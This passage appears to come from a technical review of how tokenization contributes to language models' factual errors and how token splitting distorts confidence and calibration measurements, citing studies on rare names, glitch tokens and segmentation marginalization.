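Rare names, like other rare words, usually split into more tokens than common ones. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) found this for first names in Wikipedia and a large collection of books. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined nearly half a million first names under 12 tokenizers and found that only 4,052 were single tokens in all of them. The odds that at least one tokenizer gave a name a single token rose by a factor of 2.94 with each standard deviation increase in the name's log frequency, and roughly halved with each standard deviation increase in its length.

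A study that compared a model's accuracy on one-token and multi-token names would thus mostly compare well-known people with obscure ones. To isolate the effect of splitting, it would have to hold several things fixed:

- how often the name appears in the model's training text;
- how often the particular fact appears there;
- the length of the name;
- how many similar names the model knows, and how common they are.

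One way to separate the effect of tokenization from that of rarity is to invent people, train a model on the same number of biographies for each, and vary only the tokens in their names. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) used a similar design, giving the people in synthetic biographies names averaging 21.8 tokens to test whether name length affects fact retrieval. Names that long are so unusual that the experiment has little bearing on real names of three or four tokens.

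Another way is to match real names. Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs with similar frequency, length and demographic associations, in which one name was a single token and the other had two or three. They then measured which adjectives the models' middle layers favoured for each name in settings such as hiring and lending. The two groups differed systematically. But the frequencies came from Florida's voter register, and how often each name appeared in the training text is unknown, so Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that the tokens caused the differences. They also measured impressions of people rather than factual accuracy.

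None of these studies shows that splitting an ordinary rare name into several tokens makes a model make false claims about the person or thing it names. The case for that effect is weak because it rests on a plausible mechanism and a correlation that rarity alone could explain.

### How models fail on rare entities

Models do worse on rare entities. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested entity linking, in which a model has to match a name in a text to the right entry in a database. The error rate was 31.1% for rare entities and 8.4% for others. Mix-ups between entities made up a smaller share of the errors on rare entities than on others, which suggests that similar names were not the main problem. But because the overall error rate was so much higher for rare entities, mix-ups could still have been more frequent among them.

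One of the mix-ups shows that a model can read a name correctly and still choose a more familiar entity with a similar name. The Indonesian text mentioned "Kinabalu", meaning a federal constituency, but the model chose the city of Kota Kinabalu. It had searched for the right name, but the city came first in the results and the constituency ninth.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted Llama 3 8B's answers by their subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. It divided the wrong answers into those that drew on something the model associated with the subject and those that didn't.

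| Popularity of the subject | Right | Wrong, drawing on an association with the subject | Wrong, without such an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

For obscure subjects, the model almost always answered without drawing on knowledge of the subject. The simplest explanation is that it had no such knowledge, but it would also answer this way if it had the knowledge and failed to recognise the name.

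Rarity doesn't predict every kind of error. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found a correlation of only −0.04 between a medical concept's frequency and the rate at which models invented codes for it. Models were about as likely to invent a code for a one-off abbreviation or misspelling as for a common wording, although unusual spellings normally split into more tokens. This is some evidence against both rarity and token splitting as causes of invented codes, but the frequencies came from the test data, which may differ greatly from the training text.

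The tokenizer also can't explain why models are so sure of these errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions more than 22,000 trivia questions. Mistral-7B's base model gave 97 wrong answers with at least 95% token-probability confidence, and its instruction-tuned version gave 1,366. In the other pairs, the number rose 10- to 35-fold. Instruction tuning normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so both versions of a model would have split the names the same way. Confident errors peaked for fairly obscure entities, with 10 to 10,000 page views a month.

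### When a more frequent association wins

The main rival to the fragmentation account needs no misread names. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, argue that a model states a falsehood when a frequent but false association outweighs the true one. They measure the association between part of the input, *s*, and part of the output, *o*, as

Ψ(*o*, *s*) = log [ P(*o* in the output | *s* in the input) / P(*o* in the output) ].

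The value is positive if *s* makes *o* more likely and zero if it makes no difference.

One example is a passage about a successful singer who was born in New York and never watched *The Lion King*. The passage then begins the singer's name with the token "El". A correct continuation would be "vis Crespo", since Elvis Crespo was born in New York. OLMo-7B tended to write "ton John". Elton John wasn't born there, but he wrote songs for *The Lion King*.

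Suppose each continuation appears in 1% of all outputs. If "ton John" appears in 20% of outputs when the input contains "Lion", "King" and "El", its association is ln 20, or about 3.0. If "vis Crespo" appears in 3% of outputs when the input contains "New", "York" and "El", its association is ln 3, or about 1.1. Because the first association is stronger, the model outputs "ton John" and names the wrong singer.

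Tokenization matters in this example because both names start with "El" and the model has to choose between them at the next token. But giving "Elton" and "Elvis" their own tokens would only move the choice one step earlier. The sentence about *The Lion King* made "ton John" more likely without changing how the tokenizer split either name, so the association must have caused the change. Sun and colleagues also found that such associations matched patterns in OLMo's public training text.

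Ambiguous names are even clearer evidence, since their tokens are the same whichever meaning the user intends. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) asked models for the birth date of "Boeing", and they never treated the name as a person's. Asked about "Tesla", Google's Gemma gave the birthday of the inventor Nikola Tesla. In general, models preferred the meaning with the more popular Wikipedia page.

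The account also covers rare facts. If neither the true answer nor any false one is strongly associated with the question, the model's answer depends largely on chance. Sun and colleagues offer this part as an intuitive explanation, not a proof. Their formula for combining associations assumes that the parts of the input occur independently, which is rarely true of language.

The two accounts are compatible, since reconstructing a name badly from its tokens would weaken the true association and make the model more likely to follow a false one. But they imply different remedies. If the association is at fault, changing the surrounding text should help more than changing the tokens.

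### How glitch tokens arise

A name can also cause errors because it has too few tokens. For example, it may be a glitch token, a vocabulary entry that the model cannot reliably repeat, spell or measure, often because it was rare in training.

The toy vocabulary from the first section shows how BPE produces rare tokens. The tokenizer added "es" on the way to "est", and "lo" on the way to "low". After all four merges, every "es" in the corpus is part of an "est" and every "lo" is part of a "low", so neither token occurs in the tokenized text. A model trained on this corpus would never encounter them, and their embeddings would stay close to their random initial values. If a user then typed "lot", the model would receive the token "lo" without having learned what it stands for.

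The same happens in real vocabularies. Qwen3.8-27B has a token for "rastructure", a by-product of building the token "Infrastructure". The shorter token appears only when something other than "Inf" precedes it. The token "riedenheit", which ChatGPT misspelled in the LessWrong essay, probably arose in a similar way. A token can also be rare if the developers train the tokenizer on one collection of text and the model on another.

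### How many tokens fail the tests

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models on every token in their vocabularies. Each model had to repeat the token exactly, spell it character by character and count its characters. The researchers classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed at least one of these tests. By this definition, glitch tokens made up 17.2% of the vocabulary for Llama-3.1-8B and 11.9% for Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers also counted failures under stricter definitions. The table gives their counts for five of the models as shares of the vocabulary.

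| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 9.0% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

Including the counting test widens the category considerably, since between 15% and 29% of each model's glitch tokens failed only that test. Models also miscount the characters of ordinary words. Tang and colleagues reply that most tokens pass, so a failure must reflect something about the particular token. But the two Llama models have the same vocabulary, and the larger one had 56% fewer tokens that failed only the counting test and just 14% fewer that failed repetition, which suggests that general ability matters as well.

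Repetition is therefore the best of the three tests for finding tokens that a model doesn't recognise, but even it can't show that a token was rare in training. Land and Bartolo developed a more direct method in 2024, which looks for tokens with unusual embeddings but requires access to the model's weights.

### Repairing a glitch token

The string "fortawesome" is a single glitch token in one model. When a user asked about it, the model described a game about building forts. It correctly described an icon library when the string was written with a space, as "fort awesome". The space changes the text as well as the tokens, but the model also gave the relevant answer when the researchers kept the original string and changed only its tokens.

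One way to repair a glitch token is to delete the merge rule that creates it, so that the tokenizer leaves the string in smaller pieces. On Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of the normal ones, and the total number of glitch tokens rose. Deleting the rule for "rastructure", for example, also prevents the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure".

GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces only the glitch token's ID. It prepares a table of replacements in advance:

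1. For each glitch token, it finds other segmentations of the same string that consist only of normal tokens.
2. It ranks them with a quick score, based on how often each piece and each pair of neighbouring pieces fails simple tests.
3. It tries up to eight of the best in full prompts and discards any that fail a basic test of repetition, spelling or counting.
4. It picks the one with the highest utility and stores it if it also passes four further tests.

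The utility of a replacement is

*U* = fixed / *m* − 2 × broken / *m*₊ − 0.02 × added / 8,

where *m* is the number of test prompts (12), *m*₊ is the number that the original token passed, "fixed" and "broken" count the prompts whose result changed, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the original token passed four of the 12 prompts, and a three-token replacement fixes seven of the other eight without breaking any. Its utility is 7/12 − 0.02 × 2/8, or about 0.58. If it also broke one of the four, its utility would fall by 0.5 to about 0.08, barely above the minimum of 0.05.

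On average, the method fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens, ranging from 80.5% for Gemma-4-E4B to 91.0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Under the strictest definition, which counts only tokens the model fails to repeat, it fixed 82.2%. Always splitting the token into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54% in the three models where the researchers tried it. Some tokens have no alternative, including 5% of those in Qwen3.8-27B.

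Choosing the best of several segmentations could produce some successes by chance, but the final tests used prompts that weren't involved in the choice. The method couldn't worsen the model's handling of normal tokens because it never replaces them.

### What glitch tokens do to factual answers

The most relevant result for factual errors comes from Tang and colleagues, who tested 2,000 glitch tokens on each of five models. For questions about entities whose names contain a glitch token, changing only the tokens raised the share of answers relevant to the named entity from 43.7% to 69.3%. The name, the question and the model's training stayed the same, so neither the entity's rarity nor missing knowledge can explain the improvement. Accuracy in copying a sentence that contained the token rose similarly, from 39.5% to 65.7%.

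This is the strongest evidence that tokenization can make a model describe the wrong thing, but another language model scored the answers only for relevance to the entity, not for accuracy. The result also doesn't support the idea that fragmentation causes errors. The repair split one token into several, and in these cases the model did better because it had learned the smaller tokens but not the original one.

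Such errors also seem to be uncommon in ordinary use. On four standard benchmarks, only 1.9% of questions contained a glitch token. GlitchPatch changed the input in 489 cases across the ten models, but only seven results changed, of which five improved and two got worse. A company that works with unusual product names or code identifiers could see far more of these errors.

The evidence for the leading closed models is anecdotal. Tang and colleagues cite two user reports as signs that the problem persists: a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about ChatGPT 6 repeating a token endlessly, and a LessWrong post about Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 entitled "Opus 5 glitch text". They did not test either model. Endless repetition can have other causes, and neither report shows how often glitch tokens lead to false statements.

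### Characters cut in half

Even well-trained tokens can fail in unusual combinations. A Japanese or Chinese character takes three bytes, so a byte-level tokenizer can end a token partway through a character. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) give the example of サーミ能. The tokenizer splits it into two tokens that are unreadable separately, because the first two bytes of ミ are in one and the last byte is in the other.

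The researchers built up to 100 such strings for each of five models by joining two incomplete tokens from different writing systems, a combination the model had probably never seen. They used only tokens from the better-trained half of the vocabulary. A string counted as a failure if the model couldn't repeat it correctly in response to any of four prompts. For comparison, they built strings from pairs of complete tokens with similar training and retokenized the original strings so that no cut fell inside a character.

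| Model | Incomplete tokens | Complete tokens | Same strings as the first column, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

Retokenization reduced the failures in four of the five models, even though it made the strings longer and split them in an unfamiliar way. This is good evidence that the default tokens caused most of the failures in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-Nemo. Command-R got slightly worse, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine.

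The strings are artificial mixtures that hardly anyone would type by accident. Jang and colleagues sometimes saw models confidently explain what a meaningless string meant, but they tested only whether models could repeat the strings. This was partly because models often give false explanations of ordinary terms in less common languages too.

### Sentences built to be split in the wrong place

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization*, wrote sentences that the tokenizer would split into the wrong words. They paired each sentence with a question whose answer depended on the correct reading. In one English example, they removed the space from "moves table", and the tokenizer split "movestable" into "move" and "stable". In another, they wrote "sixth island" as "sixthisland", which the tokenizer split into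 "six", "this" and "land".

Llama-3-8B got 13 of the 14 English items wrong, and GPT-4o got 9 wrong. Missing spaces can also confuse human readers, so results on these sentences are a poor guide to errors on normal English. The 231 automatically generated Chinese items are more natural because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. Error rates on those items ranged from 22.1% for Baidu's ERNIE-3.5 to 80.1% for Qwen-7B.

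These rates don't measure how common the problem is, because the researchers searched for failures. They generated items from 8,000 word pairs, kept 894 in which the wrong word had misled Qwen-7B, and selected 231 of those by hand. They also didn't retokenize the sentences, so the experiment can't show how many errors a better split would have prevented.

A comparison of two Qwen models suggests that a bad split often isn't enough to cause an error. Qwen1.5-72B has the same Chinese vocabulary as Qwen-7B but got only 40.3% of the items wrong. The selection exaggerates the difference, since the items were chosen based on Qwen-7B's mistakes. But when Wang and colleagues checked the items that only the larger model got right, they found that both models had received the same wrong tokens and the larger one had still recovered the intended meaning.

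### Tokens and the meaning of Chinese characters

Misplaced token boundaries can also affect how a model processes common words. Many Chinese characters contain a semantic radical, a component that hints at the meaning. For example, 河 (river) and 湖 (lake) both contain the water radical. Characters with the same radical tend to have neighbouring codes, so they often begin with the same byte, here E6. But 木 (tree) also begins with E6 and has no water radical, so a model that treats a shared first token as a sign of related meaning will sometimes be wrong.

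Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 to judge whether Chinese characters shared a radical, rate how similar their meanings were and pick the odd one out of a group. In all three tasks, the models' answers were systematically distorted where tokens and radicals didn't match. A similar effect appeared for words in 12 European languages when the tokens didn't line up with the suffixes.

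The models were also less accurate on characters that were single tokens than on those split into several. Rarity probably doesn't explain this, because BPE tends to give single tokens to the more common characters. As with glitch tokens, the longer token lacked information that smaller pieces would have provided. Haslett concludes that larger vocabularies with longer tokens won't solve the problem. But these tasks test meaning and categories, so they don't show that the models would state false facts about a river or a tree.

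### Tracing one false claim about a name

Suppose a model says that a small company was founded in 1985. The company was actually founded in 2011, but a larger company with a similar name was founded in 1985. The matching year suggests that the model confused the two companies, but it doesn't explain why.

The evaluator can begin by asking the model, in a new conversation, to repeat the small company's name and describe what the company does. If the model writes the larger company's name, it has probably misread or "corrected" the original. If the name is a single token and the model can't repeat it at all, the name is probably a glitch token.

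The evaluator next changes the context and the tokens separately, running each version about 20 times. In one version, the evaluator adds the company's town and industry but leaves the name in its default tokens. In the other, the evaluator keeps the original prompt but splits the name into different tokens, chosen in advance. If only the added context improves the answers, the larger company's associations were probably too strong. If only the new tokens improve them, the default segmentation is the likely cause.

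If neither change helps, the evaluator can describe the company without naming it and ask when it was founded. A correct answer would show that the model knows the year but can't recall it from the name. If the answer is still wrong, that suggests the model never learned the year, which is the most likely explanation for a company that few people have written about.

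## Measuring how confident the model was

Suppose the model that gave the small company the wrong founding year also gives the wrong name for its founder. If the model is open, an evaluator can read the probability of every token in that name. But the confidence score depends on how many tokens the name has and how the evaluator combines their probabilities, so tokenization can distort the measurement even if it didn't contribute to the error.

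### One name, several scores

Suppose the wrong name is split into three tokens, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.98 and 0.99. The first is low because the model could have started several other names instead. The other two are high because the first token largely determines the rest of the name. The table compares this with a tokenizer that has a single token for the whole name.

| Measure | Calculation | Name in three tokens | Same name in one token |
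|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.30 × 0.98 × 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of the product | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.30 + 0.98 + 0.99) / 3 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Lowest token | smallest of the three | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The model had a 29% chance of writing this name, whether the name is one token or three. But if an evaluator takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities and counts anything above 0.5 as confident, only the three-token version is a confident error. The gap between the mean and the full probability grows with more tokens. With one token at 0.30 and five at 0.98, the product is 0.27 but the geometric mean is 0.80. Rare names usually have more tokens, so averaging can make a model look most confident about the rarest names.

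Evaluators still average, so as not to penalise long answers. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses the average log-probability per token, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also adjusts token probabilities for length. Each measure has its uses:

- The product is the right figure for how likely the model was to write exactly this answer. It suits calibration tests on short answers and comparisons between rival answers to one question.
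- The geometric mean is better for ranking answers of different lengths, but only if the tokenizer splits them about equally finely. Dividing the log-probability by the number of characters avoids that condition. A nine-letter name with a product of 0.29 has about 0.20 bits per letter, however many tokens it has.
- The lowest token probability shows where the model was least sure. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) includes a version of it among six such scores, along with the highest entropy at any token.
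- The arithmetic mean has no clear interpretation as a probability, and a low value at the one token that matters barely changes it.

Evaluators can also avoid having to combine the probabilities of several tokens. For multiple-choice questions, *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) uses single-token option labels, such as A to D. For open questions, the evaluator can ask each one 20 times and count how often the same name appears in the finished answers. The number of tokens in the name doesn't affect this count.

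### The token where the model chooses

In the example, almost all of the uncertainty is in the first token. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested whether that token alone predicts if an answer is right. They skip spaces, punctuation and set phrases such as "Answer:", take the 100 likeliest tokens at the first position with real content, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1 and compute

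*φ* = 1 − *H* / ln 100,

where *H* is the entropy of those tokens. The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. It can rank answers but is not itself a probability. A model split evenly between two tokens scores 0.85, although it has only a 50% chance of writing either one.

Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each answered 1,000 questions from each of two trivia collections. Each confidence measure was scored by AUROC, which is how often a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC averaged 0.820 for first-token confidence, 0.793 for agreement among ten sampled answers and 0.700 for stated confidence. First-token confidence was significantly better than agreement in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, but it requires generating one answer instead of eleven.

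When an error is related to tokenization, the probability of the answer's first token can miss the model's uncertainty. In Sun and colleagues' example, "Elton John" and "Elvis Crespo" both began with the token "El", so a model could be sure of the first token and still be undecided between the singers. In GPT-3.5's faulty sums, the uncertain digit was at the start of the second token. The lowest probability among the answer's tokens would reveal the uncertainty in both cases, but it can also reflect a harmless choice, such as whether to begin with "The". Gabriel and Wang warn that they don't expect their score to catch falsehoods to which the model gives a high probability.

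### How one space changes calibration

Single-token answers avoid the averaging problem but not every effect of tokenization. Many multiple-choice tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the option letters. The space after the colon can go at the end of the prompt or into the same token as the letter, and the finished text is the same either way. But the letter's token is different. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space before it is token 423.

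*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models using MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for four of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, space in the prompt | Accuracy, space with the letter | ECE, space in the prompt | ECE, space with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3% | 58.0% | 7.40 | 1.74 |
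| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.4% | 57.8% | 20.34 | 20.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% | 3.91 | 4.87 |

Putting the space with the letter, as the tokenizer normally would, improved calibration in most of the models. It also changed the most accurate model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. The experiment is in effect a retokenization test, so it is good evidence that tokens alone can change measured calibration. But the benefit was less consistent in instruction-tuned models, which most people use.

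Evaluators must also choose how to treat probability that the model gives to tokens other than the option letters. Suppose a model gives "B" 0.30, the other letters 0.05 in total, and the remaining 0.65 to words such as "The" that could begin an explanation. Its raw confidence in B is 0.30, but its normalised confidence, which counts only the probability on the letters, is 0.30 / 0.35, or 0.86. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed the expected calibration error (ECE) both ways in 125 combinations of model, test and prompt. The two results differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones. A calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator specifies which definition it uses.

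### Adding up the segmentations

The product in the first table covers only one of the token sequences that a user would read as the same string *s*. One run of the model produces only one of them, so these are mutually exclusive events and their probabilities add up:

P(*s*) = Σ P(*t*), summed over every segmentation *t* in T(*s*).

Each sequence here includes the marker that ends the answer. Without it, the model might continue from *s* into a longer string.

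The probability of the canonical segmentation is a lower bound on the total probability of the answer, because no term in the sum can be negative. The two are equal only if every other segmentation has zero probability. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, suppose a model answers "lowest" as the canonical low + est with probability 0.29, as low + es + t with 0.006 and as lo + w + est with 0.003, and the other six segmentations add 0.001. The total probability of the answer is then 0.30, and the canonical segmentation accounts for 97% of it.

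Computing the sum exactly is impractical for long strings. Geh and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-hard, a class of counting problems with no known efficient method. Researchers therefore estimate the sum by importance sampling. They draw segmentations from a simpler distribution *Q*, divide each one's probability under the model by its probability under *Q*, and average the results.

*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to measure how much probability the canonical segmentation leaves out in GPT-2 and a small version of the multilingual model BLOOM. The measure is the relative difference in log-likelihood between the canonical segmentation and the estimated sum.

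| Text | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| French | BLOOM | 0.10% |
| News | GPT-2 | 0.30% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 0.45% |
| Urdu | BLOOM | 1.00% |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.31% |
| Tweets | GPT-2 | 1.56% |
| Transcribed speeches | GPT-2 | 1.99% |

The gap was usually below 0.5%. It tended to be larger for languages with little training data and for text unlike the training data, but it also depended on the model. On the same speeches, BLOOM's gap was only 0.23%.

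These percentages apply to logarithms of probabilities, so the effect on a probability depends on the length of the text. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the gap was 0.005 bits per character. Over a ten-letter name, that would raise a probability of 0.29 to about 0.30. The gap for tweets, 0.031 bits per character, would raise the same probability to 0.36.

But averages understate the problem for unusual words. In the Wikipedia text, the sampling method chose the canonical segmentation more than 99.9% of the time for nine in ten words, mostly common ones. For 0.7% of words, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic", it did so less than half the time. Rare names are also often long and unusual, so the canonical figure is least reliable for the names people most want to test when evaluating tokenization errors.

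In an extreme case from Geh and colleagues, the canonical segmentation of "Hypnopaturist" in Google's Gemma, Hyp + nop + atu + rist, had 0.04% of the word's probability, while Hyp + no + patu + rist had 99.48%. If Gemma writes the word the second way and the evaluator saves only the text, tokenizing it again will produce the first segmentation and a confidence score about 2,500 times too low. Evaluators should save the token IDs that the model wrote.

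Geh and colleagues also tested whether the other segmentations help identify the right answer. They had three models choose answers to multiple-choice questions by an estimated sum instead of the canonical probability, which raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points, depending on the model. But they used the number of samples that worked best on other questions, and accuracy improved before the estimates had settled near their true values. The improvement therefore came from giving extra weight to unusual segmentations rather than from a more accurate sum.

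*Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) later reported less encouraging results. It compared the canonical probability with the combined probability of all the other segmentations. Choosing answers by the canonical probability was more accurate in nearly every test. On a set of science questions, for example, Gemma 3 27B scored 93.4% with the canonical segmentation and at best 81.1% with the others. The exceptions included Llama 2 on medical questions, but with 250 questions per test, differences of 2 to 4 points could be chance.

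Pohl and colleagues also found a way to estimate the sum that takes less computation. Much of the non-canonical probability belongs to segmentations that differ from the canonical one by a single extra cut, so they score all of those first and then add a random selection of other short ones. They count each segmentation only once, so the total is a lower bound that rises as they add more. Importance sampling with the same number of samples gave an estimate below that bound, and therefore too low, in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and test.

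For a short name, an evaluator can do only the first step. A nine-letter name split into three tokens of three letters each has at most six segmentations with one extra cut. If these segmentations add almost nothing to the canonical probability, the others are unlikely to matter.

### Why an error can come with high confidence

Even a perfect measurement may show high confidence in a wrong answer. If a model mistakes one drug's name for another's, it may know the second drug well, and its confidence would be justified if the user had asked about that drug. A model can also be confident in a miscount if it strongly favors one answer, like the small models that answered "1" to most letter-counting questions.

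Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with letter counting as one example. They asked models how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK" and told them to reply with just the number if they knew it. The right answer is one. DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as six and seven.

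The first part of their explanation concerns pretraining. Writing a valid answer is at least as hard as recognising one, so a model that can't separate valid answers from errors will also produce errors. To make this precise, they turn the model into a classifier that accepts an answer if its probability exceeds a threshold. They test the classifier on a mixture of half valid answers and half random errors. If it misclassifies a share *m* of them, the model's own error rate is at least

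2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *V* is the largest number of valid answers to any question, *E* is the smallest number of plausible wrong ones, and *δ* measures miscalibration at the threshold. Suppose every letter-counting question has one right answer and 50 plausible wrong ones, the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, and *δ* is 0.02. The model then answers at least 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 16% of the questions wrongly.

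Standard pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because a model that is systematically too sure or too unsure could improve its predictions by adjusting its probabilities. Later training optimizes for other things and can undo this. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Even before that stage, good average calibration doesn't guarantee good calibration on letter counts, because a model can be overconfident on those and underconfident on something else.

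The second part of the explanation concerns scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best if it always guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose that each question state a confidence target *t* and that a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

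*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 60% sure of a letter count would expect to lose three points by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know.

### Whether this covers tokenization errors

The first part of the theory applies to tokenization errors but can't be used to distinguish them from errors with other causes. It doesn't depend on how text is encoded, so it also holds for a byte-level model. If tokens make it harder for a model to recognise a correct letter count, *m* rises and so does the minimum error rate, but poor counting or too little training would have the same effect.

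Kalai and colleagues classify the "DEEPSEEK" error as the result of a poor model. They note that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably counts the letters by spelling out the word, and that one obstacle it overcomes this way is the word's split into the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. But DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, so the comparison shows the benefit of reasoning and doesn't test a different tokenizer. The word's only D is a token by itself, so hidden letters could explain an answer of two or three only if V3 treated EEP, SEE or K as containing a D, which is possible but less likely than a miscount.

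The argument about scoring explains why a model gives a definite answer instead of admitting doubt, but not why the answer is wrong. How well it applies depends on how confident the model was. It fits GPT-3.5's long sums well, because the model was unsure of one digit but still gave a definite total. It fits a misread drug name poorly, because if the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95, it would answer even with a 90% confidence threshold. Penalties for wrong answers would then help only if they also taught the model to recognise names it is likely to misread.

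### Studies of stated confidence

Small models often state high confidence regardless of their token probabilities. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to state their confidence after each answer on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with up to ten options per question.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
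| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 49.7 points | 78.3 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 31.5 points | 67.3 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 19.2 points | 60.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 8.5 points | 62.5 points |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 12.5 points | 70.7 points |

On average, stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence. On easier tests, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token-probability confidence, and sometimes better. We would expect this from a model that claims high confidence nearly every time, because the claim is roughly right when most of its answers are correct. Models also sometimes fail to give a usable confidence number. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave one in only 0.2% of its replies on a test of film-review sentiment.

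*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated nearly the maximum confidence 97.7% of the time but was right 57.2% of the time. Its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554), while the entropy of the first token did better (0.701).

Measured confidence also depends on how the evaluator asks for it. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories about an object hidden in one of three boxes. In 300 of the 450 stories, the clues left more than one box possible. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of these when it could choose its own wording (such as "is" or "might be"), in 27% when the prompt allowed "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1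 to 5. The 80% may be somewhat too high, because every 5 counted as an error, even if it expressed certainty that the clues were insufficient.

The researchers also looked inside the model for the cause and found a small set of features that produced expressions of doubt. When these features were too weak, the model sounded certain. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording but only 1 of 241 errors in the numerical ratings. The researchers found no separate set of features that produced certainty, so certainty seems to be this model's default.

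If other models work the same way, a tokenization error would usually sound confident simply because nearly every answer does. But neither the audit by Karmakar and Chatterjee nor the study of the box stories varied the tokens or identified errors that tokens had caused, and both tested only small open models.

### Calibration of split words

The idea that models are less well calibrated on split words comes from machine translation. In *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020) trained translation systems for three language pairs with a BPE vocabulary and compared the confidence of each output token with its accuracy. For English to German, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.39 points when the system predicted each next token of a correct translation and 15.83 points when it continued from its own output.

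Pieces of split words were over-represented among both overconfident and underconfident tokens, and whole words were under-represented, so splitting didn't simply make the systems overconfident. Rare tokens showed much the same pattern, so rarity could explain the result. The researchers labelled each token by its confidence range, counting it as overconfident if the system as a whole was overconfident in that range. These labels don't show how well calibrated split words were as a group.

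The nearest controlled comparison is a study of Korean by Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), *How Does a Language-Specific Tokenizer Affect LLMs?* They trained two versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with the same settings but different tokenizers. The original tokenizer used 325 tokens for an average test sentence and often split Korean characters into bytes. An extended tokenizer with more Korean entries used 126. They then tested the models on predicting a missing piece of a sentence.

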